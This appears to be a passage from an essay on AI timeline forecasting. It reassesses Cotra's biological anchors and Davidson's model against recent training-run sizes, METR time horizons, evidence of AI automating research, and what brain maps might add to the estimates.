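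Crox's recalculation shows that the training requirement still matters. Davidson's model originally had AI automating the whole economy by about 2040. Crox found that the new growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034. He reached a date of around 2030 only by also cutting the training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, a step that Alexander's summary leaves out. He based the lower figure on what AI systems could already do, not on a new estimate of the brain. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, estimated the effective compute behind them, and extrapolated to 100%. The 2.5% is a rough guess, but people can check it against what AI systems do.

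Cotra's model also made early dates look too unlikely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in a review two years later that it used single values for how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. Its estimates for the anchors, by contrast, ranged over many orders of magnitude. If Cotra had treated the growth rates as equally uncertain, she would probably have put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 higher than 8%.

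### The anchors and the largest training runs

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In October the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

Cotra stated her anchors in FLOP with 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to account for the better algorithms in newer models. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, one operation after six years achieves as much as 3<sup>6</sup>, or about 730, operations did in 2020. GPT-6 Astra's effective compute is then about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The last column of the table assumes that effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year.

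| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | GPT-6 Astra, physical computing | GPT-6 Astra, effective compute | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, before adjustments | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 times over | 700,000 times over | already |
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10 times short | 70 times over | already |
| Short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 10,000 times short | 14 times short | about 2028 |
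| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 million times short | 4,000 times short | about 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30 million times short | 40,000 times short | about 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 100 billion times short | 140 million times short | about 2035 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 100 trillion times short | 140 billion times short | about 2038 |

The later dates are much less reliable because they depend on developers finding more chips, money and algorithmic improvements at the recent pace for another decade. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while, but not indefinitely.

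The result for the lifetime anchor depends heavily on how much credit is given for better algorithms. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, GPT-6 Astra's effective compute would be about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, half the anchor's median. The credit also varies between developers. For example, Grok 4's training used more data than any earlier model's, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

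### What the largest models can do

One common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates, based mostly on software tasks. In February 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours, nearly two working days, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Progress has also sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

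Alexander argues that METR's time horizons rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. His argument mixes up two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizons apply to training. A model can learn on short horizons and still do long tasks. Karnofsky, explaining the forecast, gave the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence and can then produce an essay by repeating the step. Some of the forecast's technical reviewers thought from the start that the important tasks would be of this kind. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do a day's work, which makes the reviewers' view more plausible and gives no reason to drop the short-horizon anchor before training runs reach it.

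AI has achieved some of its strongest results on software tasks whose output is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on such tasks when they require few new ideas. Its author also nearly doubled the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but only to just under 30%.

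AI already does part of that research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. On OpenAI's Codex project, the share of working days when contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Outside AI companies, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with contributing substantially to the research.

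It is harder to say how much all this speeds up AI progress. METR notes that reports of AI improving AI favour successes, and that faster progress is visible in finished models only after it has happened. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, using internal evidence from the company. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of further acceleration significant. The assessment is subjective and covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

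None of this is transformative in Cotra's sense yet, and people still direct the research that improves AI.

### Does this count against the lifetime anchor?

It counts against the anchor as Cotra used it, which assumed roughly the machine-learning methods of 2020 and steady improvements to them. Suppose the lifetime anchor on its own gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by now, and the rest of her forecast gave 5%. Since transformative AI has not arrived, the anchor's weight should fall from 5% to:

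(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) = about 1.1%

The 80% and 5% are illustrative. With any similar figures, the anchor loses most of its weight, but the forecast hardly changes because that weight was small to begin with.

Cotra's defenders can fairly reply that the lifetime anchor was always a low-end case, because she published the 5% in advance and explained why she expected the real requirement to be higher. They could also argue that her proxy was a model that would transform the world if companies ran it everywhere, and wide use takes time. This would be more persuasive if today's models could already do nearly all of a researcher's job and companies had just been slow to adopt them.

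Training runs with today's algorithms barely weaken Byrnes's case for the anchor, because it depends on an algorithm that nobody has found yet. They do show that existing methods need far more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime, if the brain performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

### Where brains still enter forecasts

Most recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do and leave the brain out. The AI Futures team, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously once its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. Going from a horizon of 14.5 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.5 doublings. If each took five months, AI would reach that horizon in the second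 half of 2027. The weak points of this calculation are its assumptions that the trend will continue and that test tasks resemble real work, and facts about neurons don't bear directly on either.

Brain maps would not help settle the uncertainties in forecasts based on research automation either. Redwood Research's estimate depends on how well AI does software and research tasks, and METR's on what is happening inside Anthropic. A July 2026 report from Epoch AI adds uncertainty about how well millions of AI researchers could divide up their work and combine the results. If they do this badly, progress could stay limited even after AI automates research.

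Davidson's model still relies a little on biology. To estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing a fifth of people's tasks to doing all of them, he considered, among other things, how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. Better maps could improve his measure of brain size by replacing neuron counts with synapse counts, but they would not make it easier to compare a mouse's abilities with a monkey's, and that comparison is probably the larger source of error.

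The brain matters more to arguments about how far algorithms can still improve. If a person learns with less computation than a language model, then better methods must be possible, and AI researchers might find them. The size of the gap depends on the brain-compute estimate:

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in a lifetime of learning | GPT-6 Astra's training, by comparison | Time to close the gap at three times a year |
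|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 100,000 times as much | 10.5 years |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 times as much | 6.3 years |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 times as much | 2.1 years |

At the low end of Carlsmith's range, researchers could improve algorithms at the current pace for a decade before they matched the brain. At the high end, the brain would be evidence for only two more years of such progress, though algorithms might still surpass it. If AI takes over its own research, the gap between current algorithms and the brain could help determine how far AI can improve without more chips.

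The comparison is rough, because evolution gives a baby a head start and GPT-6 Astra learns about far more subjects than any one person could. A version of the argument based on data doesn't use the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra's estimate that GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text depends on how much language people take in, which researchers can measure without looking inside a brain.

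Brain maps could narrow the range of FLOP/s estimates for the brain, which would show forecasters how large the gap is between AI and the brain, although maps have done little to narrow the range so far. Together with recordings of how synapses change, they could also reveal how the brain learns so much from so little, which could help AI developers close the gap.
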